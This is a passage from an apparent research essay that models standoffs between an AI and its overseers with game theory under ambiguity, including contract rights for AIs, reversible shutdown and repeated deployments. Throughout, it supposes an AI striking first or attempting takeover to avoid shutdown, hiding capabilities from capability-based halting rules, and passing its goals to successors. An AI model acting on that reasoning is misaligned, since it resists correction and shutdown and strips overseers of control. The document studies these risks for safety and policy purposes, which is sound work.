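A party's payoff is this benefit minus the cost of its own effort. Because of the square, effort is worth more to one party when the other tries harder. The jump to 1 represents the difference between peace and a war of very low intensity.

The cost of effort determines the outcome without ambiguity:

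- If c is below ε, full effort is dominant and peace follows.
- If c is between ε and 1 − ε, there are two equilibria without randomising, one with full effort on both sides and one with no effort at all.
- If c is above 1 − ε, making no effort is dominant.

Eichberger and colleagues consider the middle case the realistic one. In that case, partial effort is never a best response, so each party effectively chooses between full effort and none. Full effort corresponds to restraint and no effort to a strike, although the game involves no actual attack.

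If ε = 0.1 and c = 0.4, peace gives each party P = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A party that makes no effort while the other tries its hardest gets F = 0.1, and a party that tries alone gets S = 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. If neither tries, each gets W = 0. With no optimism, peace remains an equilibrium as long as w is at most 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625 for both parties. If optimism is above 0.375 for both, peace is the only equilibrium.

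These figures come directly from the payoffs because Eichberger and colleagues' published proof contains a minor error. Its expression for the gain from full effort omits the jump to 1, which in this example would rule out peace even between parties who face no ambiguity. Correcting the error does not change their conclusion that enough pessimism destroys the peace and enough optimism secures it.

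For other values, the limit is (1 − ε − c)/(1 − 2ε). Raising the cost of effort from 0.4 to 0.7 lowers the limit from 0.625 to 0.25. At a cost of 0.4, peace would hold even with the most pessimistic attitudes that Kilka and Weber found (w of about 0.37), but at 0.7 the average attitude would be enough to break it.

Garret FitzGerald, a former Irish prime minister whom Eichberger and colleagues quote, thought that the Northern Ireland peace process could not have succeeded without ambiguity. He mentioned ambiguity about the IRA's relationship to the party Sinn Féin, its commitment to disarm and the meaning of the ceasefire. In the model with the lower cost of effort, a large enough increase in ambiguity (δ) secures peace if both sides have a pessimism (α) below 0.625, but destroys it if both are above 0.625.

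An AI and its overseers might play a similar game over transparency. If the AI discloses only part of its reasoning, the overseers may gain little, because the dangerous part could be in what remains hidden. Both could gain much more if the AI disclosed everything and the overseers made a real commitment not to use it against the AI. But if the AI discloses everything and the overseers don't honour that commitment, the AI is worse off than if it had disclosed nothing, so a pessimistic AI would keep quiet even if it expected them to honour it.

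### When each side wants to match the other

Restraint in an assurance game and effort in the peace-making game are strategic complements, which is what economists call moves with the increasing differences described earlier. Eichberger and colleagues study two players who choose such strategies from a continuous range and benefit when the other chooses a higher one. They prove that if either player becomes more pessimistic, both players' strategies fall in the highest and lowest equilibria, and that more optimism raises them. Eichberger and Kelsey prove a similar result for any number of players with finitely many strategies, provided each player cares only about some total of what the others do.

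Under some technical conditions, enough ambiguity leaves only one equilibrium. Several equilibria can exist because each player responds to what it predicts the other will do, and more than one prediction can be self-fulfilling. A player with very little confidence in its prediction hardly responds to it. If the players are also pessimistic enough, the remaining equilibrium is no higher than the lowest equilibrium without ambiguity, and if they are optimistic enough, it is no lower than the highest.

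In a standoff with two moves, the share α determines which equilibrium remains. As δ approaches 1, a player strikes if its α is above its limit for w and holds back if its α is below that limit. The AI with a limit of 0.25 would therefore strike under extreme ambiguity even if it resolved only 30% of that ambiguity pessimistically and the other 70% optimistically.

In price competition, one side's pessimism can harm both sides. Eichberger and colleagues consider firms that sell similar products and want to charge more when their rivals do. The table uses one of their demand functions, in which a firm sells 2 plus its rival's price minus twice its own price, and each unit costs 0.5. Profits are scaled so that each firm earns 100 without ambiguity. A pessimistic firm has w = 0.4 and no optimism, and its worst case is a rival that sells at cost.

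| | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm pessimistic | 100 | 100 |
| Only firm 1 pessimistic | 97.8 | 94.9 |
| Both firms pessimistic | 93.4 | 93.4 |

When firms competed in output, the rival gained what the pessimist lost. Here both lose, and the confident firm loses more because the pessimist wins some customers by undercutting it.

Eichberger and colleagues find that an owner can profit from an optimistic manager in this market as well, because the manager charges more and the rival responds by doing the same. In an assurance game, overseers could similarly benefit from giving the shutdown decision to someone the AI knows to be hopeful about its intentions. The same optimist would be quick to strike in chicken, so the overseers need to know which game they are in before they choose.

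### Contract rights for AIs

The formula for the limit is a way to compare remedies. A remedy helps keep the peace if it raises P or S, lowers F or W, or reduces the ambiguity each side faces.

Salib and Goldstein want to raise P by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. In their original conflict game, a lone attack was worth 5000 and peace only 3000, so peace was impossible whatever the players believed. A contract not to attack would not solve this, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. They rely instead on ordinary trade, in which an AI might, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use for its own goals.

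In the model, a completed trade is worth 3 to each side. Without enforceable contracts, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with 0, so the two sides don't trade and each keeps 1. If courts enforce the deal, cheating leaves each side with 2, so both prefer to keep their promises. AIs also need property rights, so that people can't confiscate their earnings, and the right to sue, so that people can't use threats to dictate the terms.

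An attack ends trade that could otherwise continue for a long time. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from attacking. The revised payoffs follow, with the AI's listed first.

| | Overseers attack | Overseers trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5000 | above 5000, above 5000 |

Salib and Goldstein recognise that this is an assurance game, which they call a stag hunt, and that mutual attack is still an equilibrium. They expect peace because both sides gain much more from trade than from conflict. Under ambiguity, though, peace requires P to be well above F, and whether it is depends on how many trades both sides expect.

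| Expected trades | P | Highest w that keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.001 |
| 1,784 | 5,352 | 0.26 |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 0.80 |

When trade is only just more valuable than an attack, almost any pessimism is enough to cause a first strike. With about 7% more trades, peace would hold between players with average human attitudes to ambiguity.

Salib and Goldstein also work through a three-round version in which P = 12, F = 10, W = 2 and S = 0. These payoffs are twice those used at the start of this section, so the limit is again 0.5. The two equilibria in this version tie on risk dominance, a standard test of which equilibrium is safer when players are unsure of each other. For two equilibria like these, the test compares P − F with W − S, and both differences are 2. Salib and Goldstein, however, describe peace as the only risk-dominant equilibrium.

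They also make the generous assumption that players value later trades as much as earlier ones, and suggest that dropping it would only raise the number of trades required. But a player that values each trade at 99.9% of the one before it can't get more than 3000 from trade, however long it continues. The figure has to be above 99.94% for the total to reach 5000. The payoffs are only schematic, and larger trades would relax this requirement, but an impatient AI might prefer to attack even with perfect contract enforcement.

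### Objections to contract rights

The most obvious objection is that advanced AIs may not want anything that people can sell. Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she is better off paying an accountant $300 to do it. An AI that can do everything better than people might likewise hire them for less valuable tasks, such as looking after its servers. This works only if people can live without whatever limits the AI's output. An AI that is short of chips can pay people in food and energy, but one that is short of energy may prefer to let them starve.

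Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that comparative advantage is not enough to keep peace between AIs and people. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people gives up resources to them only if their help is worth at least as much as those resources. Suppose people need 5% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and the AI would lose 3% of its output without them. Their help is still worth something to the AI, but it would rather do without that help than give up 5% of resources. As AIs come to need people less, the gains from trade shrink to nothing, and contract rights no longer give an AI a reason for peace.

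Mohseni assumes that AIs will become more independent of people as they grow more capable, but acknowledges that new kinds of work for people could prevent this. Salib and Goldstein already exclude AIs so powerful that they need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. Mohseni also asks whether people end up better off than they were before AI, while Salib and Goldstein ask whether people and AIs fight. An agreement could prevent fighting but still leave people poorer.

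Ambiguity makes the problem more urgent. If trade gradually loses its value, P falls towards F and the limit on w falls towards zero. In Salib and Goldstein's revised game, a player with w = 0.26 attacks once P is below about 5350, even though continuing to trade would still be worth more than attacking.

People could also keep the peace by making an attack worse for the AI. In Mohseni's model, the outcome depends on the value of people's help plus the damage they could do if talks broke down. In the example above, the ability to destroy 10% of the AI's output would be more than enough to secure the 5% that people need. But as the AI grows, the same amount of damage becomes a smaller share of its output, so the deterrent has to grow too. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch that works only some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after a takeover,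 either of which would reduce F.

Another objection is that rights would let AIs accumulate the wealth and power they need for a takeover. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference to AIs that people can easily control or to AIs that nobody can stop. For those in between, they say, conflict is almost certain without rights, so at worst rights delay it. They admit that a delay could make the eventual conflict much worse. They would therefore require AIs with rights to disclose how they use computing power, and would ban them from investing in weapons or improving themselves without supervision.

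This reply assumes the original game was a prisoner's dilemma. If it was an assurance game, peace was possible without rights, and giving AIs more resources might raise F by more than trade raised P.

Another worry is that people could not take rights back after granting them to AIs. Salib and Goldstein think they could, because a frightening incident would unite people against AIs and the rights would not prevent people from acting. This may reassure the overseers, but it gives a pessimistic AI more reason to strike. If people would revoke every AI's rights after one AI did something terrible, a well-behaved AI's worst case is still being shut down for what another AI did.

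### Making a shutdown reversible

In Salib and Goldstein's game, contract rights raise P but leave S at zero. One way to raise S is to suspend AIs instead of deleting them. Alexander and Simon (2026) propose this in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, in reply to warnings from Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark that giving AIs rights could make them harder to switch off.

Alexander and Simon argue that US law could recognise some future AIs as persons with a right to continued existence and still require an off switch. Deleting such an AI might be hard to justify, but suspending it while storing its weights and current state would be more like quarantine or pretrial detention, which the law already allows for humans. They do not think current systems qualify for such rights, and they do not recommend building systems that would.

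In the example of the AI that might face shutdown anyway, suppose a suspended AI has a one-third chance of running again, in which case it gets the 0.6 it expected from compliance. S rises from 0 to 0.2, and the limit on w doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. If the chance is one-half, S is 0.3, the same as W, so no amount of pessimism would make the AI strike.

The promise has to exclude AIs that resist. If an AI had the same one-third chance of running again after a failed takeover, F would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 and W from 0.3 to 0.44. Attempting a takeover would then be worth as much to the AI as peace, even if the overseers held back, so the slightest pessimism would lead to a strike. A right to continued existence that no AI could forfeit would therefore be less effective at keeping the peace than a conditional promise, unless AIs that had resisted stayed suspended for much longer. The chance of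 running again also has no value to an AI whose goal has a deadline that would pass while it was suspended.

The kind of legal status an AI has also matters. Salib and Goldstein compare the rights they envision to those of corporations, but Alexander and Simon point out that a government can dissolve a corporation whenever it chooses. Contract rights like a corporation's would let an AI earn money but would not protect it from deletion.

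The November proposal *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further. It would give AIs inalienable ownership of their weights and of the computing resources they need to exist. This would raise S for the AI, and also P, because the arrangement is meant to protect AIs from each other as well. But overseers would be more exposed to a takeover if they could not take computers away from an AI they suspected. Their own S would probably fall, so less pessimism would be enough to make them strike first. The protection also needs an enforcer. Mohseni argues that once people have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI, whose goodwill people would depend on, or a constraint inside the AI itself.

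The overseers can raise their own S by making a takeover attempt easier to recover from, for instance by keeping independent backups of critical systems. With P = 6, F = 5 and W = 1, raising S from 0 to 0.5 raises their limit from 0.5 to about 0.67. Making a fight less damaging has the opposite effect, as it did in chicken. If better planning raises their W from 1 to 3 and changes nothing else, their limit falls to 0.25.

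### Making responses more predictable

The remaining option is to reduce δ without changing the payoffs. An AI with α = 0.8 and a limit of 0.25 refrains from striking first only if δ is at most about 0.31. Overseers could reduce δ by publishing the conditions under which they would shut an AI down, and then keeping to them. Sudden decisions without a published standard, like the American export controls of June 2026, would increase it.

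Predictability helps only if the AI can predict that its overseers will answer restraint with restraint. An AI that knows its overseers will delete it next month, whatever it does, faces little ambiguity and has a strong reason to strike. Mutual striking is an equilibrium even when δ is zero, so the overseers need to change what the AI expects as well as how confident it is. A very optimistic AI, however, may hold back precisely because its overseers are hard to predict, and clearer rules could bring back the conflict equilibrium that its optimism had removed.

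Salib and Goldstein would address the AI's expectations by granting AIs rights before they become dangerous. People could take everything that a weak AI produces, so choosing to trade with it means giving something up and is good evidence that they mean to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein argue that even if legal rights changed nobody's payoffs, rights could still show AIs which equilibrium people intended to play. This seems right, but early trade shows how people treat AIs they do not fear, and a pessimistic AI may doubt that the same people would be as generous once they had something to lose.

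The overseers must also be able to predict the AI, since pessimism on either side can end the peace. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein oppose general privacy rights for AIs, which an AI could use to hide new capabilities. Mohseni identifies a harder problem with rules that require overseers to halt any AI above a certain level of capability. Such a rule makes the overseers predictable, but it gives every highly capable AI a reason to hide what it can do, even if it shares their goals. If hiding is easy enough and highly capable AIs are not too common, all of them hide in equilibrium, and the overseers can no longer use tests to find out which kind of AI they face. Mohseni therefore recommends not basing decisions to halt an AI on its capability alone.

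## Standoffs that unfold over several moves

An AI and its overseers will probably deal with each other many times, over tests, deployments and updates. Each side can then reward or punish the other for its earlier actions. A successful all-out strike ends their dealings, so a repeated game can describe only limited strikes, such as an AI sabotaging some of its work or overseers confiscating what the AI has earned.

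Suppose the two sides play Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma ten times. Ten rounds of peace would give each side 30,000, and ten rounds of mutual strikes only 10,000. But both sides know that the tenth round is the last, so each does better by striking in it. Since both will strike in the tenth round whatever happened before, restraint in the ninth earns no reward, and they strike then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both sides strike from the start.

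Game theorists call this backward induction. It makes peace impossible in a series of any length if the last round is known and each side is certain that the other reasons the same way. Refusing to look ahead does not help, because *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* points out that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game has strikes in every round. Saklakov's model avoids the problem because the AI in it faces the same risk of shutdown in every period and never reaches a last one.

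### Restraint in the first of two rounds

Dow and Werlang showed that backward induction can break down under ambiguity even in a prisoner's dilemma played only twice. The example below uses Salib and Goldstein's payoffs but meets Dow and Werlang's definition of equilibrium.

The table gives a player's total payoff over two rounds from two of its possible plans against each of three opponents. A late striker holds back in the first round and strikes in the second. A strict starter strikes in the first round, and a tit-for-tat opponent holds back. In the second round, these last two copy the player's first-round move.

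| Player's plan | Against a late striker | Against a strict starter | Against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain, then strike | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Strike twice | 6 | 2 | 6 |

A player that is sure it faces a late striker should strike twice. Suppose instead it expects a late striker but cannot rule out a strict starter, so it gives the late striker a capacity of 0.4, the strict starter a capacity of 0, and the two together a capacity of 1. This is the same as allowing any probability of a late striker from 0.4 to 1 and judging each plan by its worst case.

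- "Restrain, then strike" does worst if the opponent is certainly a late striker, which makes it worth 4.
- "Strike twice" does worst if the probability of a late striker is only 0.4, which makes it worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6.

Every other plan is worth less than 4, so the player holds back in the first round and strikes in the second, which makes it a late striker. If both sides have these beliefs, each correctly expects the other to be a late striker, so the beliefs form an equilibrium. The strict starter has capacity zero and is outside the support, but fear of it prevents strikes in the first round.

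The capacity assigned to the late striker must be at most 0.5 for this to work. By Dow and Werlang's measure, the player's uncertainty about whether it faces a late striker must be at least 0.5, which is high. The result does not depend on how players revise their beliefs between rounds, because striking is better in the second round whatever they believe.

It is easy to imagine overseers who, like the strict starter, begin with tight restrictions and relax them only if the AI has behaved well. The example works, though, only if the overseers have a matching fear about the AI.

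The fear also has to be this specific to produce restraint. Under the neo-additive rule, the worst case is an opponent that strikes in both rounds, which leaves a player that holds back first with 1 and a player that strikes twice with 2. The best case is an opponent that never strikes, which gives the same two plans 8 and 10. Pessimism and optimism therefore both favour striking. Restraint earns no reward under the prediction either, because a player that expects it in the first round will still strike in the second. With neo-additive beliefs, neither side can be expected to hold back in the first round, whatever δ and α are.

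Dow and Werlang's result therefore depends on which kind of pessimism the players have. It also depends on the definition of equilibrium. The first version of their paper has two definitions, and backward induction fails only under the one that permits maxmin play.

*A notion of subgame perfect Nash equilibrium under knightian uncertainty* (2000) builds the equilibrium backwards from the last move and still finds that a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can have cooperation in its early rounds. This suggests that the result does not come merely from treating a game with two rounds as a single choice between plans.

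### A small chance of a cooperative opponent

In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson explained early cooperation differently, using ordinary probabilities. In their account, each player thinks there is some chance that the other is committed to tit for tat.

In the table, let q be the probability of tit for tat and 1 − q that of a late striker. "Restrain, then strike" is worth 4 + 4q and "strike twice" is worth 6, so the player holds back in the first round if q is at least one half. In a longer game, a much smaller q is enough. A player that is not committed to tit for tat can imitate one that is, and its opponent has reason to cooperate as long as the commitment might be real. Both sides gain from many peaceful rounds, and the strikes come only near the end.

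Pessimistic players respond differently to such an opponent. Suppose a player expects a late striker with a capacity of 0.4 and merely cannot rule out tit for tat. The worst case for both plans is then a late striker, which makes them worth 4 and 6, so the player strikes twice. Rothe (1999), in *Rationality, Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium Concepts in Normal and Extensive Form Games*, describes this as the main difference between the two explanations. Uncertainty-averse players consider possible harmful opponents but ignore benevolent ones. The strict starter affects their choice because it would harm a player that struck.

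An AI gains little by persuading pessimistic overseers that it might be unusually kind. It would influence them more by making them think it might retaliate, although in an assurance game that fear could lead them to strike first.

Rothe (2011), in *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games*, criticizes the approach of Kreps and colleagues on two grounds. The first is that the modeller must specify the probability of each kind of irrational opponent before there are any data. The second is that these opponents are not really irrational, since the model treats them as rational players with unusual preferences. The first criticism seems especially strong for AI, since nobody has a record of earlier standoffs from which to estimate how many systems play tit for tat. But the ambiguity approach has a similar problem, because the modeller has to choose which opponents the player fears.

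### The centipede game

All-out strikes need a different model, one in which the first strike ends the game. The centipede game has this form. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue. Continuing slightly lowers the mover's own payoff and greatly raises the other player's. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2017), in *Ambiguity and the Centipede Game*, compare the game to two countries disarming in stages.

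Suppose an AI and its overseers have two turns each, and let stopping the game stand for a strike. The payoffs are illustrative.

| Turn of the first strike | Who strikes | AI's payoff | Overseers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | overseers | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | AI | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | overseers | 3 | 5 |
| no strike | – | 6 | 4 |

Each time a side waits, it gives up 1 and the other gains 3. At turn 4 the overseers would get 5 by striking and 4 by waiting, so they would strike. Expecting this, the AI would strike at turn 3 to get 4 rather than 3. By the same reasoning, the overseers would strike at turn 2, so the AI strikes at turn 1. It gets 2 and the overseers get nothing, although both would have done better if neither had struck before turn 4.

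In experiments, people usually let the game continue for a while. The standard prediction requires many steps of eliminating bad moves, and Eichberger and colleagues suggest that people may continue because they doubt that their opponent carries out all of them. The researchers find that this doubt makes no difference if players are averse to ambiguity. The first mover still strikes at once, because striking gives a certain payoff and pessimism makes certainty more attractive. Moderate optimism, however, can sustain cooperation for many turns.

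In the example, the AI at turn 3 expects the overseers to strike next, but it gives extra weight h to the best case, in which they never do. Waiting is then worth 3 + 3h to the AI, which is at least as good as the 4 it gets from striking if h is one-third or more. The overseers can foresee this, so at turn 2 they expect to reach turn 4 and get 5. If they give extra weight w to the worst case, in which the AI strikes at turn 3 after all, waiting is worth 5 − 3w to them. That is at least as good as the 3 they get from striking if w is two-thirds or less.

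The peace can therefore last until turn 4 even if the overseers are fairly pessimistic, as long as the AI is optimistic. The overseers strike on that turn, and the AI gets 3 instead of the 6 it hoped for.

Optimism can prolong peace in the centipede game because an AI that strikes at turn 3 can get at most 4, while one that waits could get 6. It cannot do so in the twice-played prisoner's dilemma, because a player's best possible outcome there comes from striking an opponent who never strikes back.

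Other equilibrium concepts lead to different conclusions about the centipede game. *A notion of subgame perfect Nash equilibrium under knightian uncertainty* finds that its backward construction cannot account for how people play the game in experiments. An earlier paper by Dow, Orioli and Werlang could explain the same experiments with equilibrium under uncertainty, without that construction. Rothe's thesis finds that players whose aversion to uncertainty is bounded stop somewhere between the first turn and the last. So pessimists always strike immediately in the theory of Eichberger and colleagues, but not in every theory of ambiguity.

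### Revising beliefs after a surprise

In a game with several moves, players learn from what they see. Eichberger and colleagues use a rule called generalised Bayesian updating. If a player gave an event the probability π(E) and then observes it, the new degree of ambiguity is

δ′ = δ / (δ + (1 − δ)π(E)).

The player also updates its prediction in the ordinary way, while α stays the same. δ doesn't change if the player fully expected the event, but it rises to 1 if the player thought the event impossible, and the player then stops relying on its prediction altogether.

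Even a moderate surprise can lead overseers to strike first. Suppose they have δ = 0.1 and α = 1 and are in an assurance game where they hold back as long as w is at most 0.5. If the AI does something harmless that they had given a 10% probability, δ rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or about 0.53. They now strike first, even if they still predict that the AI will leave them alone.

This result depends on the updating rule. An alternative rule divides the capacity of each event by the capacity of what the player has observed, as Bayes' rule does with probabilities. For a wholly pessimistic neo-additive player, this removes all ambiguity after any event with a positive probability, so the overseers in the example would hold back. Rothe explains that this rule is optimistic because it treats whatever happened as good news. He prefers the Dempster–Shafer rule, which treats it as bad news and, for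 wholly pessimistic neo-additive beliefs, gives the same answer as generalised Bayesian updating.

Updating can also lead the AI to abandon its own plan. In the earlier centipede, suppose the AI has δ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, so that w and h are both 0.2. It thinks the overseers have a 50% chance of letting turn 2 pass and will strike at turn 4 if the game gets there. At turn 1, the AI prefers a plan to let both of its turns pass, worth 2.6, to a plan to strike at turn 3, worth 2.5. But if it reaches turn 3, its δ has risen to about 0.57. Waiting is then worth about 3.86, less than the 4 from striking, so it strikes.

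No updating rule can prevent such reversals in every case unless beliefs are ordinary probabilities. Eichberger and colleagues therefore assume consistent planning, which means players correctly predict their own later choices and plan around them. Under this assumption, the AI above would know at turn 1 that it would strike at turn 3.

A surprise can make an optimistic player more peaceful. With the same δ and α on both sides, h is normally 0.2, too low for the AI to let turn 3 pass, but it rises to 0.5 after a complete surprise. If the AI is certain that the overseers will strike at turn 2 and they wait instead, the surprise makes it let turn 3 pass, so overseers who foresee this would rather wait. But if the AI expects them to wait, it is not surprised and strikes at turn 3, so they would rather strike at turn 2.

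Any definite prediction about turn 2 is wrong once both sides know it. This illustrates Eichberger and colleagues' finding that under ambiguity, a game with perfect information may have no equilibrium without randomising. In one equilibrium with randomised predictions, the AI lets turn 1 pass, and the overseers then strike with probability two-thirds.

Kilka and Weber's estimates of average human attitudes would lead to the same circle. If both sides have an α above two-thirds, they strike even after a complete surprise, and the standard prediction of a strike at turn 1 still holds.

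### What a surprising move says about the opponent

In this standoff, backward induction predicts that a rational AI will strike at turn 1, so the overseers reach turn 2 only if the AI has acted irrationally. Yet to use backward induction at turn 2, they have to assume that the AI will be rational from then on.

Rothe builds an equilibrium concept on the opposite assumption, that a player's departure from rational play is evidence that the player is irrational. The theory does not predict what an irrational player will do, so an opponent who is extremely averse to uncertainty stops reasoning about equilibrium and switches to maxmin play.

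Rothe gives the example of a player who can take a certain payoff of 4 or enter a second game in which it can't get more than 3. If it enters, the other player must choose between a safe move worth 0 and a risky one, worth 1 if the entrant plays sensibly and −99 if it doesn't. Under subgame perfection, the other player should choose the risky move, since a sensible move is better for the entrant whatever the other player does. Rothe recommends the safe one, because the entrant has already given up at least 1 for no reason.

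This attitude seems sensible for overseers whose AI does something that doesn't fit the goals they thought it had. Their model of the AI has failed, so it would be odd to rely on it for the next move.

But others can exploit such caution. In a second version of the example, the certain payoff is only 2, and the entrant gets 3 if the other player is cautious and 1 if that player takes the risk. If the other player starts with at least a 1% doubt that the entrant is rational, the risky move is never worth it. The entrant knows this, so it enters and gets 3. An AI could likewise gain from seeming slightly unpredictable if the overseers' cautious response suited it.

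In the four-turn centipede game, Rothe's assumption of extreme ambiguity aversion leads to the usual outcome without requiring either side to believe that an irrational opponent will become rational again. Overseers who reach turn 2 compare a certain 3 from striking with a worst case of 2 from waiting, so they strike, and the AI strikes first.

Lo takes a more conservative approach in *Extensive Form Games with Uncertainty Averse Players*. As Rothe summarises it, every distribution in a player's set must give positive probability to the same plans of the opponent, and these plans must all be best responses, given updated beliefs, wherever play is expected to go. This rules out the strict starter from the twice-played game, which had positive probability under only some of the distributions. Giving it positive probability under all of them would not be allowed either, because it is not a best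 response.

Sequential optimality, a more recent concept, instead places the ambiguity in the opponent's type. Players may not know which type they face, but they know what each type would do. The concept therefore suits overseers who are unsure of an AI's goals, for instance whether they are hostile. Players evaluate their plans with the smooth model, and each player's plan must be optimal at every point it could reach. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with known payoffs, however, there is no ambiguity about types, so backward induction applies as before.

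### Deployments with an end in sight

Overseers usually replace an AI model within a year or two, and a capable model could foresee this. If each deployment is a round of a prisoner's dilemma and the replacement date is fixed, backward induction implies that both sides strike from the start. Ambiguity prevents this only in special cases, such as when one side fears that the other is a strict starter.

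Changing the last round is more reliable. Suppose the overseers promise to store the AI after its final deployment and run it again later, and that this turns the last round into an assurance game for both sides, with P = 6, F = 5, W = 1 and S = 0. The last round now has a peaceful equilibrium as well as a violent one, so both sides can plan to keep the peace in that round if nobody has struck before, and to strike otherwise. A side that strikes in an earlier round then gains 2 at once but loses 5 in the last round, so restraint is worthwhile in every round, even though all the earlier rounds are still prisoner's dilemmas.

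Pessimism is a threat mainly at the end of such a series. If either side's w is above 0.5 when the last round arrives, that side will strike regardless of what happened earlier. Earlier restraint then brings no reward, so peace breaks down in the preceding rounds as well. A surprise in an earlier deployment could have this effect by raising δ, so overseers may want to investigate odd behaviour promptly. An explanation could restore some confidence in their predictions before the last round.

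The overseers could also leave the end date open. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. In a simple case, each round is followed by another with probability p, and any strike leads to strikes in every later round. In Salib and Goldstein's game, restraint is then worthwhile if p is at least (F − P)/(F − W), which is one half.

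Vagueness about the date can make a pessimistic AI less willing to hold back, though. An AI that estimates p at 0.6 but gives extra weight w to the possibility that this round is the last acts as though p were 0.6(1 − w), so it holds back only if w is at most one-sixth. If its estimate is 0.9, w can be as high as about 0.44. Overseers who want to avoid a fixed end date should therefore make it clear that the AI is likely to continue, rather than just refuse to say when they will replace it.

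Experience may weaken cooperation as well. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that people in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas learn to cooperate only up to some threshold round, and that cooperation unravels as they gain experience. A new model trained on records of earlier deployments could start with much of the equivalent experience.

The game ends with the deployment only if the AI does not care what happens afterwards. If it cares about its successors and expects them to share its goals, its overseers can still reward or punish it through how they treat the next model. This makes the game longer for the AI, but also gives it a reason to pass on its goals, and the overseers would probably regard doing so as a strike.

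## Whether ambiguity explains more than ordinary fear

An AI may strike first because it gives extra weight to the possibility of a shutdown, or because it thinks a shutdown is fairly likely. Theories of how fear starts wars predate the theory of games under ambiguity, and most use ordinary probabilities. If theories with ordinary probabilities explain the same behaviour, the parameters δ and α may be unnecessary.

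### Schelling's reciprocal fear

Suppose a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each might, because he fears the other will or because he thinks the other is afraid of him. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through rounds of such reasoning between two rational players.

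Schelling's first model, which also appears in the book version (1980, *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*), is an assurance game with payoffs of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a surprise attack on a peaceful opponent, 0 for simultaneous attacks and −0.5 for being attacked. Each player also has a known probability of attacking when it should not, either irrationally or by mistake.

If this probability is 0.2 for both players, choosing peace is worth 0.64 to each and attacking is worth 0.4, so neither attacks on purpose. If it is 0.8 for one of them, peace is worth −0.14 to the other and attacking is worth 0.1. The other player therefore attacks in self-defence, and the first foresees this and attacks too. Fear adds nothing to the initial probabilities below a threshold of 0.5, and above it war is certain. This model has no gradual spiral, but Schelling got one by replacing the calculating players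 with nervous ones, each of whom becomes slightly more likely to shoot when the other becomes more likely to. Later in the same work, he got one from rational players whose warning systems can give false alarms.

He also observed that a player can gain from being less able to surprise its opponent. He compared the players to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. Similarly, overseers who always gave an AI notice before a shutdown would have less to gain from striking first, so the AI would have less reason to fear them. But the notice would help an AI that meant to resist.

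A year before his paper on ambiguity, Ellsberg analysed the nuclear standoff with ordinary probabilities in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He defined the Soviet Union's critical risk as the probability of an American strike at which the Soviets would be indifferent between striking and waiting. In his model, a striker gets the same payoff whatever the other side does, so F equals W and the critical risk is (P − F)/(P − S). This is the assurance threshold from earlier, with a probability in place of w.

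Ellsberg used the idea of critical risk to question a plan to put vulnerable American missiles in Europe. The missiles would hardly reduce what the Soviet Union could gain by striking first, but they would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviets. Their critical risk would fall, so a weaker suspicion of an American attack would be enough to make them strike.

### Strategic risk

In Schelling's first model, the fear starts with a player who might attack irrationally or by mistake. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) shows that fear can matter even when both players are rational and almost certain of the payoffs.

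In their model, two groups decide in every period whether to attack, and the game ends when either does. P is now the total value of lasting peace, with later periods discounted, and F > W > S. If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, it can last whenever P is at least F for each of them. W and S don't matter because neither group expects an attack.

Suppose the value of peace varies a little, and each group sees only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of it. In the most peaceful equilibrium, a group keeps the peace if its estimate is above some cutoff. In a symmetric game, if one group's estimate is exactly at the cutoff, the other group's estimate is about as likely to be below the cutoff as above it, so the chance that the other group attacks is about one half. The first group is then willing to hold back only if P − F is at least W − S.

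Better estimates do not remove this problem, because a group at the cutoff still faces an even chance of attack. As the errors shrink towards zero, peace survives if

(P₁ − F₁)(P₂ − F₂) > (W₁ − S₁)(W₂ − S₂),

provided that P is above F for both groups. If the left side is smaller, immediate conflict is the only equilibrium that survives small errors. An AI and its overseers could be in this position if each had its own estimate of how long the AI would remain useful.

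In a symmetric game, strategic risk has the same effect on peace as a w of 0.5. Peace requires P to be at least F without strategic risk, and above F + (W − S) with it. Two pessimists who expect restraint need P to be at least F + (W − S) × w/(1 − w). At w = 0, this is the same as the condition without strategic risk. At w = 0.5, it is the same as the condition with strategic risk, except that P can also equal F + (W − S).

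### More weapons and unequal strength

More destructive weapons on both sides lower F, W and S. Without strategic risk, only the fall in F matters, so such weapons always make peace easier to keep. With strategic risk, they can make peace harder to keep if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker. The numbers below are illustrative, and w = 0.26 is the human average from earlier.

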